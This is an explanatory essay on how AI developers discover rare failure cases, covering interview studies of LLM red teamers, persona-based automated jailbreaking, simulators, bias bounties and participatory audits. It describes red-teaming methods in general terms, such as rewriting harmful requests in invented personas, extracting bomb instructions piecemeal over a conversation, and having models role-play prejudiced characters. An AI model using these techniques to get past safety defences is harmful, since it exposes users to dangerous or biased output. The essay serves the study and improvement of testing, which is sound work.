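Red teamers don't need a specification or a labelled dataset, so in principle they could look for anything. The practice comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. AI companies borrowed the idea from computer security, where the red team plays the attacker and the blue team defends. This history may partly explain why red teamers so often imagine a user who is trying to make the system misbehave.

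For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse datasets for red teaming language models. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. They worked in eight countries, none in Africa or Latin America.

Twenty of the 22 described red teaming as searching the space of all possible combinations of text for prompts that make the model produce something harmful. They judged their work by the share of attempts that succeeded, how much of the space they covered and how varied the prompts were. The other two thought of it as detecting bad content, such as hate speech or contradictions, and measured how well the results matched labels people had already agreed on.

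Searchers need some way to recognise success, and this limits what they can look for. Many interviewees took their definition of harm from an existing dataset or taxonomy. One considered their dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a published list of risks. The same interviewee used OpenAI's moderation tool to pick out suspicious prompts, and kept only those that drew a response which Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled harmful. Filtering saves a great deal of reading, but the resulting dataset can't contain any harm that either tool fails to recognise, so it is a poor source of cases for improving those tools.

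Reused datasets can also be less varied than they look. One interviewee found that most entries in a collection of more than 100 harmful actions were rewordings of one another. A tester who sees a model refuse 50 versions of a request for help with burglary learns little about how it handles other harmful requests.

Nineteen of the 22 worked on single exchanges, in which the tester sends one prompt and judges one answer. This is cheaper and easier to automate, but it misses harm that builds up over a conversation. A model may refuse to explain how to build a bomb when asked outright, then give the instructions piece by piece to someone who hides the purpose. Single-exchange tests can also miss harm to people with no bad intentions, such as a lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot every night, because each message may not look alarming on its own.

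The interviewees knew that harm depends on place and language. A foreign researcher in South Korea couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home. Another interviewee asked a model whether long phone use would affect their eyesight. The answer in English was that it would ruin their sight, while the answer in Chinese was not to worry and to keep using the phone. Yet none of the 22 had worked with experts from outside computer science specifically on red teaming. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also found that the interviewees seldom said whom they were trying to protect.

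Only three of the interviewees came from industry, though the researchers had invited 16 people from companies. They found all their candidates through public datasets and papers. The study therefore provides little evidence about the large AI laboratories, whose red teams work mostly in private and may well include chemists, doctors and native speakers of many languages. It is better evidence about the public datasets, which other researchers download and reuse.

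### What employers want red teams to find

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or related work in technology companies, outsourcing firms, universities and government projects. More than half had been doing it for less than a year.

Timing greatly limited what the red teamers could usefully find. Eleven said that red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, a serious design flaw is expensive to fix. One red teamer recalled that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the blue team should win to avoid a lot of trouble later. Another team got into a weather-prediction system through a back door, paused its sensors and generated false disaster warnings. Managers at first thought the warnings might make good promotional material for social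 media, but later became furious and ordered the team to stop.

Differences in team size and seniority can add to the pressure. In one government project, the red team had six junior members and the blue team had 17 senior engineers. If findings that cause more work are less welcome, a junior tester has good reason to report a rude answer but not a flaw in the architecture.

Some teams had little choice about what to look for. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. Checking for listed terms is quick and shows a regulator that the company has followed the rules. But a chatbot can give dangerous advice without using any of the listed terms. An engineer at an online shop said the company aimed to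 be the second-least compliant in its industry because it expected regulators to pursue the least compliant company.

Few of the interviewees used research on users. One company recruited users for its red team but chose them for being aggressive, which made them good stand-ins for attackers but not for people likely to be hurt. When Ren and colleagues asked whom red teaming was meant to protect, the answers included teenagers, people easily taken in by misinformation, and the customers of the company's own shop and nobody else.

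Experts help, but they don't necessarily know how people will use the product. Psychologists advising one team on a therapy chatbot supplied standard questionnaires. Users would presumably have answered the questions in a clinic, but they became impatient when a chatbot asked them, so the team had to shorten the questionnaires.

The 17 participants described their own workplaces, and Ren and colleagues recruited some of them through other participants. The keyword lists reflect Chinese regulation, and companies elsewhere may have different habits. But companies outside China also have an incentive to avoid finding problems late in a project, when they are expensive to fix, and starting testing earlier would weaken that incentive anywhere.

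### Is severity a better guide than frequency?

Critics say that red teaming looks for dramatic misuse more than everyday harm. Majumdar and colleagues argue that testers concentrate on flaws in the model and neglect how people use it. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues similarly complain that the focus on malicious users leaves out people whom a system harms in ordinary use, for instance by treating their dialect as a sign of low status.

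Some harms are much worse than others. A model that helps someone make a poison gas could kill many people, so a safety team has good reason to focus on that rather than on tactless remarks. Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend that developers rate how severe each possible failure would be and use the ratings to decide what to test and fix first. For a self-driving car, misidentifying a drink can on the road should count as less severe than failing to recognise a pedestrian. One of the Brazilian developers used similar reasoning when he said he would test extreme values only in critical code.

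This is a good argument against ranking by frequency alone, but nobody knows the probability of the worst harms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives 200,000 people a year mildly bad advice, which a team scores at one unit of harm each. It might also help someone cause a disaster, which the team scores at a billion units. If the chance of the disaster is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected harm is 100,000 units, half that of the bad advice. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is a million units, five times that of the bad advice. A team can't tell from experience which probability is right, because three years without a disaster would rule out only an annual chance above about 63%, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

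The score for the bad advice is also uncertain and depends on who assigns it. If the people who received the advice scored it at six units instead of one, its total would be 1.2 million, and it would outrank the disaster even at the higher probability.

Red teamers make such judgments, often quickly. One of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees, a doctoral student in the United States, filled a dataset mostly with requests for help with illegal acts, judging fake news about celebrities "not as severe". A red teamer in China instead named people who easily believe misinformation as the group to protect. Another, at a different firm in China, had seen in a user survey that older people who received one false warning from an AI system were unlikely to trust it again, which could matter a great deal in a real storm.

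Illegality is only a rough guide to severity, because laws differ and many illegal acts are minor. An interviewee in Israel, whose team was building a dataset about social stigmas, kept the stigmas that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. That was a practical choice for a product aimed at Americans. If somebody reuses the dataset in India, it could lack a stigma about caste because that stigma meant nothing to the people who drew up the list.

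Even dramatic harms are hard for computer scientists to rate. One interviewee pointed out that a model may answer a request for bomb-making instructions with nonsense that wouldn't work. Another said that judging a recipe for poison gas takes a professional. A team without a chemist may therefore overrate the danger of an alarming but useless answer, or miss a dull one that would work.

Severity is still more than a matter of taste. Almost anyone would put the pedestrian above the drink can, and most people would put mass poisoning above a rude reply. Disagreement is more likely over harms that raters have never experienced or heard of. Ranking by severity could also help some of the people whom ranking by frequency neglects. Companies told Afsaneh Rigot that arrests of queer people through dating apps were "edge" cases. An arrest would rank near the top of most lists of harms, but only if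 somebody on the team knew that the police were using the apps.

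## How can developers find cases they have never seen?

Ranking cases by severity works only for cases somebody has already thought of. To find others, a developer needs new information, and the methods differ mainly in where they get it. Some get more out of the developer's own records. Others use a model trained on much broader data, people outside the company, or cautious driving in a new city.

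### Searching the developer's own records

A model with a good average score may still do badly on a group of similar cases, and researchers have written many programs that look for such groups. Under the definition in *Domino* (2022), an early method, a model has a problem with a subgroup if

accuracy inside the subgroup < accuracy outside it − ε,

where ε is a margin that suits the application. This is easy to check for groups that the data already identifies, such as age bands. The harder task is to find groups that nobody has labelled.

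Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, use a kind of model that reaches its answer in two stages. To diagnose a skin lesion, for example, it would first estimate whether concepts such as "dark skin" and "asymmetry" apply, then use those estimates to decide whether the lesion is a melanoma. Their program collects the cases in a held-out set that the model got wrong, and then takes three steps:

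1. It changes each concept estimate to see which ones most affect the final answer.
2. It groups the wrong cases by the model's estimates for those influential concepts.
3. It describes each group by the concepts that do most to set it apart.

A developer might learn from this that the model misses melanomas on dark skin. But the program can only describe a group using concepts on its list, and it can only group errors from the held-out set. If that set contains no patients with dark skin, the program can't find these errors.

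Someone also has to interpret the groups of failures that discovery programs find. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs on which a model often failed to detect an object, and asked them to describe where it went wrong. A description counted as correct if the model was at least 20 percentage points less accurate on photographs that matched it. The students' descriptions were correct 35% of the time for randomly chosen failures, and 49% and 73% of the time for groups from two discovery programs. Only the improvement to 73% was statistically significant. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the programs' groups.

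Johnson and colleagues had to leave out 44 of the 180 descriptions because they couldn't find 15 matching photographs for each. A developer would have the same difficulty with a rare case. Someone may correctly guess that a car's software fails to detect people with handcarts, but the developer can't confirm it from a dataset that contains only two handcarts.

Developers can use a language model to guess what might cause errors, instead of relying only on their own data. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose conditions such as "bicycle lying on the ground", then checked whether errors became more frequent in images that fitted the condition better. On their benchmark, which includes street scenes, 73% of the ten top-ranked examples were right, compared with 63% for an earlier method. However, their program discards a guess if too few images match it.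 The benchmark also can't show whether the program finds errors nobody expected, because three experts decided which kinds of error to include and the team erased all the others from the tested models' results.

Records omit details as well as whole situations. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that hospitals usually check for failures by sorting patients according to recorded attributes, which can't reveal a problem caused by an unrecorded property of the image. Grouping similar images automatically may not help either, because training teaches a network to ignore variations that seem irrelevant to the diagnosis.

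Once developers find a subgroup on which a model performs poorly, they can generate more examples of it. *SafeFix* (2025) describes a program that finds rare subgroups with high error, generates images of them and retrains the model on those images. This helps with cases developers have seen too rarely, but they need another way to decide which images to generate for cases they have never seen.

### Generating scenes the fleet never met

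In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that can show the company's software a tornado, a lion or a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus. It is based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a model that learned how scenes look and change from a very large collection of videos and can generate a scene a user can move through.

A robotaxi measures distances with lidar, so testing it takes more than ordinary video. Waymo therefore trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data in the format of Waymo's sensors, along with matching camera images. Presumably this training used recordings in which Waymo's cameras and lidar captured the same scene. The resulting model can produce lidar data even for things that appeared only in Genie 3's original training videos. Waymo's cars have probably never scanned an elephant, for example, so it would be hard to check how closely the simulated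 lidar data for one resembles real data.

Engineers can control a simulation in three ways. They can change how the car drives, for instance to see what would have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of yielding. They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users. Or they can describe what they want in words, which is how Waymo made its strangest examples.

The prompts therefore depend on what the engineers think of. Waymo presents its "friendly elephant" under a heading that puns on "long tail". An elephant on the road may be a joke in San Francisco, but it is a hazard in parts of South Asia, and an engineer in Assam would probably ask for an aggressive elephant at night, on a road beside a tea plantation.

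The published examples are a showcase, and Waymo may well test its cars on much more ordinary scenes. The lack of trams in the showcase doesn't mean the tests have none. But the examples don't show that the simulator makes the cars safer. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluations with the announcement.

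Waymo's simulator can convert an ordinary dashcam or phone video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded in the same place. This may be more useful for finding unfamiliar cases than the simulator's more spectacular features. Waymo's examples come from Norway, Utah and Death Valley. A driver in Zurich could supply a video of a tram stop without knowing which details an engineer in California would find surprising.

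### Simulating other people

Developers of language models can also ask a model to imitate people unlike themselves. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) starts with up to 150 harmful requests from a public collection. GPT-4o rewrites each request as a particular character might phrase it, the model under test responds, and GPT-4o judges whether the response is unsafe. The characters include expert attackers, such as a political strategist, and ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor or a stay-at-home mother.

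The program can also invent its own characters. For each request, it proposes a new character, scores the new and current characters from 0 to 1 on how well they suit the request, and keeps the one with the higher score. The table shows averages for six models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A higher variety score means the prompts repeat fewer words.

| Method | Attempts that drew an unsafe response | Variety of wording (0 to 1) |
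|---|---|---|
| Existing automated method, no characters | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| With invented experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| With invented ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

The invented experts were clearly better at breaking the models' defences, but this is weaker evidence that the method finds unfamiliar harms. Every prompt began as a request on an existing list, so the yoga instructor asks for things that already worried the people who wrote the list. The variety score measures only wording, so it doesn't show whether the harms are new. GPT-4o judges the attacks, so a harm it fails to detect would count as a failed attack.

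The characters can be stereotypes too. The most distinctive terms in the stay-at-home mother's successful prompts included "homemade", "mom discreetly" and "prohibition era". In a separate study, 11 professional AI evaluators tried an interactive version of the program, and one remarked that most of the prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group. Ten of them, though, based at least one character on themselves, which gave the program a real person to start from.

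Deng and colleagues recommend describing a person's circumstances, such as working nights or caring for a parent, instead of traits their group is assumed to have. They also advise teams to check which identities are missing from their set of characters, because the set can be as skewed as a dataset. For high-stakes uses, they want someone from the relevant community to review or help write the characters.

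### Hearing from people outside

A real person can report something that nobody at the company thought to ask about. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, noticed that Twitter's image-cropping software favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021) recounts how his tweet led many other users to run their own tests over a weekend. Twitter then analysed the tool internally and partly withdrew it.

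Incident reports like Madland's and the Austin school district's reports about Waymo are useful because they describe problems that have actually happened to someone. But they come after the event, and only if someone notices the problem and can get the company's attention. Koopman wants companies to fix an edge case the first time they see it, without waiting for an embarrassing news story.

Twitter had already studied its cropping software itself, but in 2021 it sought more reports by running a bias bounty, a contest that pays outsiders for finding unfair behaviour. Entrants had a week to examine the code, for prizes totalling $7,000. According to Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people*, the winner showed that the software favoured slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces. Another entry found that it cropped out elderly and disabled people,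 and the contest also revealed a bias against Arabic writing.

The rules of a bounty affect what people look for. In its bounty, Twitter gave more points for harms that affected more users. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) cites a critique by the Algorithmic Justice League, an American campaign group, which observed that this scoring discourages people from looking for harms to small groups such as trans people. It repeats the preference for common cases that a bounty could have corrected.

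Kucenko and colleagues found only five bias bounty programmes from 2021 to 2024, though they may have missed some because they excluded sources that weren't in English. American organisations ran all five, and one programme accepted entries only from people in the United States. Twitter hasn't run another public bias bounty programme.

In a user-led audit, people who use a system test it and describe what they find harmful. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 students at an American university to do this with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. One student, who was from Pakistan, thought the pictures of "Pakistani people" looked fine until seeing those of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. A developer could have run the same comparison, but would have needed a reason to choose those two groups out of thousands of possible pairs.

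The students submitted 164 reports, which covered some groups more than others. Of the labels they used for the people affected, 37.1% concerned race and 31.7% gender. No report was labelled with both education and disability. Online workers then checked the reports, which filtered them further. In a few cases the researchers understood the harm but most of the checkers didn't, possibly because the student belonged to a group with few members among the checkers.

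AI can make such audits more productive. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 students spent 12 minutes trying to make a shopping chatbot fail without help and another 12 with AI tools that suggested attacks, spotted possible failures and drafted reports. With the tools, the average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and the average student tried 3.3 kinds of attack, up from 2.5. As a group, however, the students had already covered every kind of attack and failure on the researchers' lists without help. The tools spread known ideas to more students, and the lists had no category for recording new ones.

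Some students also began to imitate the suggestions, and they submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. Such help suits a developer that wants more examples of known problems, but one that wants to learn about new problems should probably let people write their own reports first.

The people a developer invites to test a model can change what it is tested for. IMDA, Singapore's digital development agency, brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries for an exercise described in its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). Before testing four language models, the experts chose the main kinds of bias to look for in each country. The Indian experts added caste to the list, and the South Koreans added physical appearance.

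The experts wrote as ordinary users would and found 1,335 biased responses that the reviewers accepted. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked well. The experts got 86.1% of the biased responses with a single prompt, though the scoring encouraged single prompts. They got 69.4% of the biased responses in regional languages, perhaps partly because they wrote better in those languages than in English. In 2026 the agency invited a broader group of over 80 people from 14 countries, but the organisers still decided what the group should look for, which this time was leaks of private data.

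Even a perfectly representative group of users would miss harms they can't see, such as answers in their language that are less helpful than the English ones. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) adds that audits tend to find harms people can feel and report, and can miss those that arise from how someone uses a personalised system. People who have given up on a product are also unlikely to volunteer to test it.

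### Entering a new place slowly

The most direct way to learn what is common in a city is to drive there. A developer that had never heard of trams would discover them on its first day in a city full of them. A company can start with a few cars and human drivers ready to take over, then add cars and remove the drivers as it gains confidence. If ten cars each drive 100 miles a day, then about once a day they will encounter something that happens once per 1,000 miles.

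Those ten cars would take nearly three years on average to meet something that happens once per million miles. With 1,000 cars, the company would meet it every ten days. The rarer local cases therefore tend to appear only after the company has expanded, when a shared fault affects far more cars. Koopman explains the recent run of robotaxi incidents this way, saying that more vehicles driving more miles in more cities meet more edge cases. A small trial that ends in September also doesn't show how the cars handle snow. A company can use what it learns to delay its launch in some places. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a model fails to recognise stop signs in snow, so the company holds it back from snowy areas.

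Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants to handle situations that the software can't. Koopman thinks that robotaxis can't yet do without them outside very restricted conditions, and he gives four requirements for making the arrangement safe:

- The car must recognise when it needs help.
- The assistant must understand the situation, including what happened before the call.
- The assistant must have enough time and control to resolve it.
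- The company must keep dangerous mistakes by assistants acceptably rare.

In the January school bus incident in Austin, the car met the first requirement by asking an assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered wrongly, which is the kind of mistake the last requirement covers. The number of requests also matters, because a power cut could make hundreds of cars ask for help at once.

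The first requirement matters most for unfamiliar cases. Each call for help records a situation that the software had trouble with, so the calls are a useful source of new scenarios. But the car calls only when its confidence is low, and Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in edge cases. The models that would have hit Jutta Treviranus's friend in her wheelchair grew more confident with further training, so a car using them would probably not have called for help.

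| Method | Source of information | What it can reveal | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for weak subgroups | The developer's own test data | Patterns among recorded errors | Situations and details that nobody recorded |
| Generating scenes | Broad video data and engineers' prompts | How a car reacts to events its fleet never met | Events nobody requests; mistakes in the simulation |
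| Simulating people | A language model's picture of other people | New ways of making known harmful requests | Concerns that only real members of a group would raise |
| Incident reports, bounties and user audits | People outside the company | Problems that users notice and developers don't | Harms users can't see; people who don't report |
| Staged entry with remote assistants | Local streets and calls for help | What is common in the new place | Rare local events; cases where the car is wrongly confident |

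### Does very broad training data solve the problem?

Waymo argues that most driving simulators learn only from their company's own recordings and so are limited by what it has recorded, whereas Genie 3 has learned from a vast range of videos. If a model has learned from almost everything, the developer's vantage point might hardly matter.

This argument has a lot of merit. A model trained on other people's videos can generate a scene with an elephant, which no reweighting of San Francisco's traffic data can do. The videos contain information that the developer's own data lacks.

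But the videos have a reference distribution too, which is what people choose to film and share. People film tornadoes because they are rare and dramatic. Few would film a woman pushing a handcart across a road at six in the morning, even if she does it every day. Broad video data may therefore be a better source of spectacular events than of ordinary ones missing from a developer's records.

Image generators also learn from very broad collections, but they can still have gaps. *FailureAtlas* (2025) describes a systematic search for their errors and attributes some of them to subjects that were unusually rare in the training data. It cautions that adding more data might not fully fix these errors. The poorer pictures of Pakistani people also came from a broadly trained model. Newer models probably do better, but a developer would still have to check how well they depict the places and people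 the developer knows least about.

A second vantage point is still valuable if its gaps are different. Suppose a developer's own data lacks 10% of the situations its cars will meet, and the video collection lacks 20%. If the gaps are unrelated, only 2% of situations are missing from both. If the videos lack everything the developer's data lacks, the figure stays at 10%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Some overlap seems likely, because a street that few people film may also be one where few robotaxis drive.

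The overlap could grow if developers use similar models for every step. Park and colleagues warn that automated testers might reproduce the blind spots of the models they test. If one model proposes the scenes, a related model generates them and a third rates their rarity, as Gemini did for Waymo's public dataset, all three may miss the same cases.

Broad models are most convincing as a way to produce cases that somebody has already named. A developer could use one resident's report of the woman with the handcart to simulate a thousand crossings, in rain, at dusk or behind a parked van. Without that report, an engineer would have to think of her, just as the engineer who typed "elephant" had to think of an elephant first.

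## Who should decide which rare cases matter?

Suppose a robotaxi company asks the public for reports and receives 300 cases, including the woman with the handcart. The engineers can't work on all of them this year, so someone has to decide whether her case comes before kangaroos or Halloween costumes. The company can't get that order from a log, because ranking cases by frequency or severity depends on judgments about whose harm counts and how much. Developers usually make the decision themselves, but the people who might be hurt, regulators, or public bodies that test AI systems could make it instead.

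### The case for leaving it to developers

Developers know how the system works, can replay a failure to see what went wrong, and pay for the repair. A resident who asks for a car to brake earlier for handcarts may not realise that it would then also brake for shopping bags. Developers can also act fastest. In the school bus case, Waymo installed a correction across its fleet in under two weeks, which no outside body could have done.

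But the violations in Austin continued after Waymo said it had dealt with them. A developer that decides which cases matter usually also decides when it has fixed them, and it may use the same incomplete data for both decisions.

Developers also don't bear all the consequences of their mistakes. A recall is expensive, but a company loses almost no money when a user gets a thin answer in Thai. Ren and colleagues add that companies have a reason to keep red-team results quiet, because publishing them could damage the company's reputation. They cite a survey of leading experts on artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people at most mental tasks), in which 98% agreed that laboratories should assess risks before release, commission outside audits and bring in external red teams. Few people in the field, then, seem to want developers to decide alone.

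### Do the people affected see more?

A resident who crosses the road every morning may know things about it that the developer doesn't. Standpoint theory turns this observation into a general account of knowledge. Feminist philosophers and social scientists developed it from the 1970s, adapting Marx's view that workers can understand capitalism better than owners do. Sandra Harding, one of its best-known defenders, set out her version in *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991). The argument runs roughly as follows:

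1. What people notice depends partly on what they do all day and what happens to them.
2. Societies give different groups different work and different risks, so groups differ systematically in what they notice.
3. People with little power have to learn how powerful people think in order to get by, while powerful people can often afford to know little about them.
4. Powerful people also have a motive not to look closely at arrangements that benefit them.
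5. Inquiry that starts from the lives of people with little power will therefore reveal things that other inquiry misses or distorts.

The first two premises support the modest claim that position affects what people notice. Donna Haraway argued similarly in her 1988 essay "Situated Knowledges" that all knowledge comes from a particular place and body. She mocked the pretence of "seeing everything from nowhere". A developer's log can make that pretence easier to believe, because a table of data covering a million miles doesn't look like anyone's point of view.

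It is hard to deny that people's positions affect what they notice, but that doesn't settle who should decide which rare cases matter. Engineers have a position too, and they notice things that no resident could, such as a fault that appears once in each of 500 cars. Belonging to a group is also only a rough guide to what someone has noticed. A person who uses a motorised wheelchair might never think of Jutta Treviranus's friend, who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet.

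The stronger claim is that people in marginal positions see better. This is plausible on some subjects. Someone who uses a wheelchair knows how wheelchairs move and also sees people walking every day, while an engineer who walks may know only about walking. But critics object to the claim as a general rule. The philosopher Louise Antony described a "bias paradox": if every view is partial, it is unclear from what standpoint anyone could judge one to be better. Hardship can also distort people's views, since they may come to accept a demeaning picture of themselves. And marginal groups can want opposite things. A blind pedestrian may want electric cars to be louder, while a night-shift worker who sleeps during the day may want them quieter.

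The paradox has a decent answer, at least for cars. Engineers can compare two lists of cases without needing a neutral position, by running both in a simulator and seeing which one exposes more serious failures.

Harding argues that a standpoint takes work to achieve and that anyone can start an inquiry from marginal lives. She doesn't claim that marginal people are automatically right, and Haraway likewise warned against romanticising the view from below. This makes the theory more believable but less useful for choosing who decides, because an engineer who studied the lives of people with handcarts could then stay in charge. There is also a democratic argument, which doesn't need standpoint theory, that people who face a risk may deserve a say simply because it is their risk, even if they know no more about it than the engineers do.

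### Asking people to attack a stereotype about themselves

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 South Koreans to red-team chatbots for prejudice against people like them. All 20 had experienced stereotypes about *jibangdae*, a derogatory word for universities outside the Seoul area. Many Koreans assume graduates of these universities are less able, which can hurt the graduates' chances of being hired and even of marrying.

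Each participant had a 45-minute session to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, express the stereotype. They filled in general prompt templates from experience. One private tutor had heard that parents in one area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, and asked the model to imagine such a parent gossiping after interviewing a tutor. In the model's response, the parent called the tutor shabby and lacking in confidence.

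The group made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. The participants also marked what was harmful in each response. Some of it was crude abuse, but in 27 instances the model described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it. Some responses advised the graduate to overcome it by personal effort. A filter for insults would presumably miss such advice.

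The success rate is weaker evidence. The participants judged their own attacks, and in 37 of those attacks they told the model to play a prejudiced character, which makes a prejudiced answer less surprising. No group of outsiders tried the same task, so the study can't show that outsiders would have found less. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which members of a targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than other people did. This supports the modest claim about noticing, but it doesn't establish whose ratings were right.

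Participants' distress and negative feelings rose sharply during the session, each by about one standard deviation of the individual changes. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group, although their self-esteem as individuals hardly changed. One said it felt as if "the whole world is speaking to me", because the model had learned from so many people. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Yet 14 wanted more time, and most were willing to do it again. The study had no control group or later follow-up, so we don't know how much of the distress came from the stereotype being about the participants themselves, or how long it lasted.

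Some participants also labelled responses they found painful as safe, because the model had cited statistics and they didn't trust their own discomfort. This is a problem for the stronger standpoint claim, since the people with the most relevant experience discounted that experience when judging the responses.

To protect participants, the researchers had people trained in counselling watch for distress, let participants stop at any time with full pay, and provided a guided meditation afterwards. They also excluded seven applicants whose answers to a trauma questionnaire suggested a risk. That was surely right, but it may have removed some of the people whom the stereotype had hurt most, and the study would then have missed whatever they would have noticed. Kim and colleagues suggest that future red teams also count a good, unprejudiced answer as an achievement, so that participants don't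 succeed only when a model's output insults them.

### Benchmarks that communities help to write

Affected people can also write test questions, which is less distressing than provoking insults. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, describe an Indian project called Samiksha, which tests how language models answer health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. It has three stages:

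1. Researchers interview civil-society groups that work on health and draw up topics and marking criteria from what they hear.
2. Paid workers who speak the languages write questions on those topics.
3. Paid workers rate the models' answers against the criteria and say which of two answers they prefer.

Five groups and 15 question writers produced 810 questions, including some that a translated medical exam would be unlikely to contain. One writer had heard that women who often wear jeans at night are less likely to have children, and asked if it was true. Another had dengue and wanted to know if papaya leaves would help.

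The writers also had a vantage point. All 15 used chatbots regularly, and 14 had gone to university. They were 19 to 36 years old, though one of the topics was caring for older people. The examples they received also influenced them. After seeing a sample question about snakebite, several wrote about rat bites.

Project staff would like AI judges to do more of the rating, because people can't rate tens of thousands of answers cheaply. But the scores of two AI judges correlated at about 0.40 with each other and only 0.13 with people's scores. Handing the ratings to AI would therefore remove much of the community's influence, even though the questions would still look local. The human raters, however, found it hard to tell whether medical advice was accurate.

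The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that wants the public to have more say over AI, co-founded Samiksha. *Democracy and AI*, the non-profit's review of its work in 2025, reports that Samiksha has grown to more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages, with over 100,000 ratings by people. The non-profit also runs Weval, a platform where people who aren't programmers can write tests for AI models. Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, the non-profit and local groups used Weval to ask models practical questions about voting. Most models gave generic answers that were little use to voters, often even when the prompt supplied the local context.

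Weval also covers political bias, a subject on which the people affected disagree. About 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives discussed what would make an AI system politically biased. They produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria, with over 70% agreement across the political groups. The Collective Intelligence Project says that Weval's results have influenced how laboratories tune and release models, but it gives no example of a release that changed. The project also lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft Research as partners, which gives it access but makes it less independent.

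*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) provides more direct evidence that local judgments can change a model. It summarises research covering 11 cultures, in which models passed standard checks for toxic language but local annotators still found some of their answers insensitive or harmful. Such answers became much less common after researchers trained the models on local people's preferences.

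Mona Sloane and colleagues object that participation can be a way to extract work from people. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), they warn of "participation-washing", in which a company points to the people it consulted but still makes all the decisions itself. Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed participatory AI projects in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) and found that most of the projects consulted people on limited matters and few gave them real control.

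Samiksha illustrates the objection, although its organisers plainly mean well. Writers earned 10 rupees a question, so the 810 questions cost 8,100 rupees, or less than $100. The civil-society groups were unpaid, though Hamna and colleagues plan to pay groups in future. The groups had wanted a small role because they were short of staff, and giving them more say would have meant more work. Neither the groups nor the writers could stop anyone from releasing a model that did badly.

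### A regulator that chose the test population

Regulators can make every company test on the same kinds of people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has done this for pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger and estimate the oxygen in the blood from the light that passes through. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light, so the reading can be too high for people with dark skin.

In its 2013 guidance, the FDA asked oximeter makers to test their devices on at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin or 15% of the group, whichever was more. In December 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a comparison of oximeter readings with blood tests. When the oximeter gave a fairly reassuring reading of 92% to 96%, the blood test showed dangerously low oxygen 11.7% of the time for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients.

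The way of scoring the test helped to hide the problem. The guidance judged most finger clips by one figure for everyone tested, a root-mean-square error of no more than 3 percentage points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readings are off by 2 points for eight lighter-skinned people and by 4 points for two darker-skinned ones. The combined error is

√(0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 4²) ≈ 2.5,

and the device passes. If a quarter of the people have dark skin, the error is still only about 2.6. Recruiting more people with dark skin doesn't help much unless the maker also has to report their results separately.

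In January 2025 the FDA proposed guidance that deals with both problems. The agency would ask companies to test on at least 150 people, at least a quarter of them with dark skin, and to compare errors between skin tones. With a rule like this, a careful company isn't the only one paying for a bigger trial.

It also came very late, since researchers had reported less accurate readings in Black patients by 1990. The regulator had known to ask for at least two people with dark skin, and that minimum may have made the matter look settled. A regulator's blind spot can affect every product on the market, not just one developer's.

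### Rules for AI data and driverless cars

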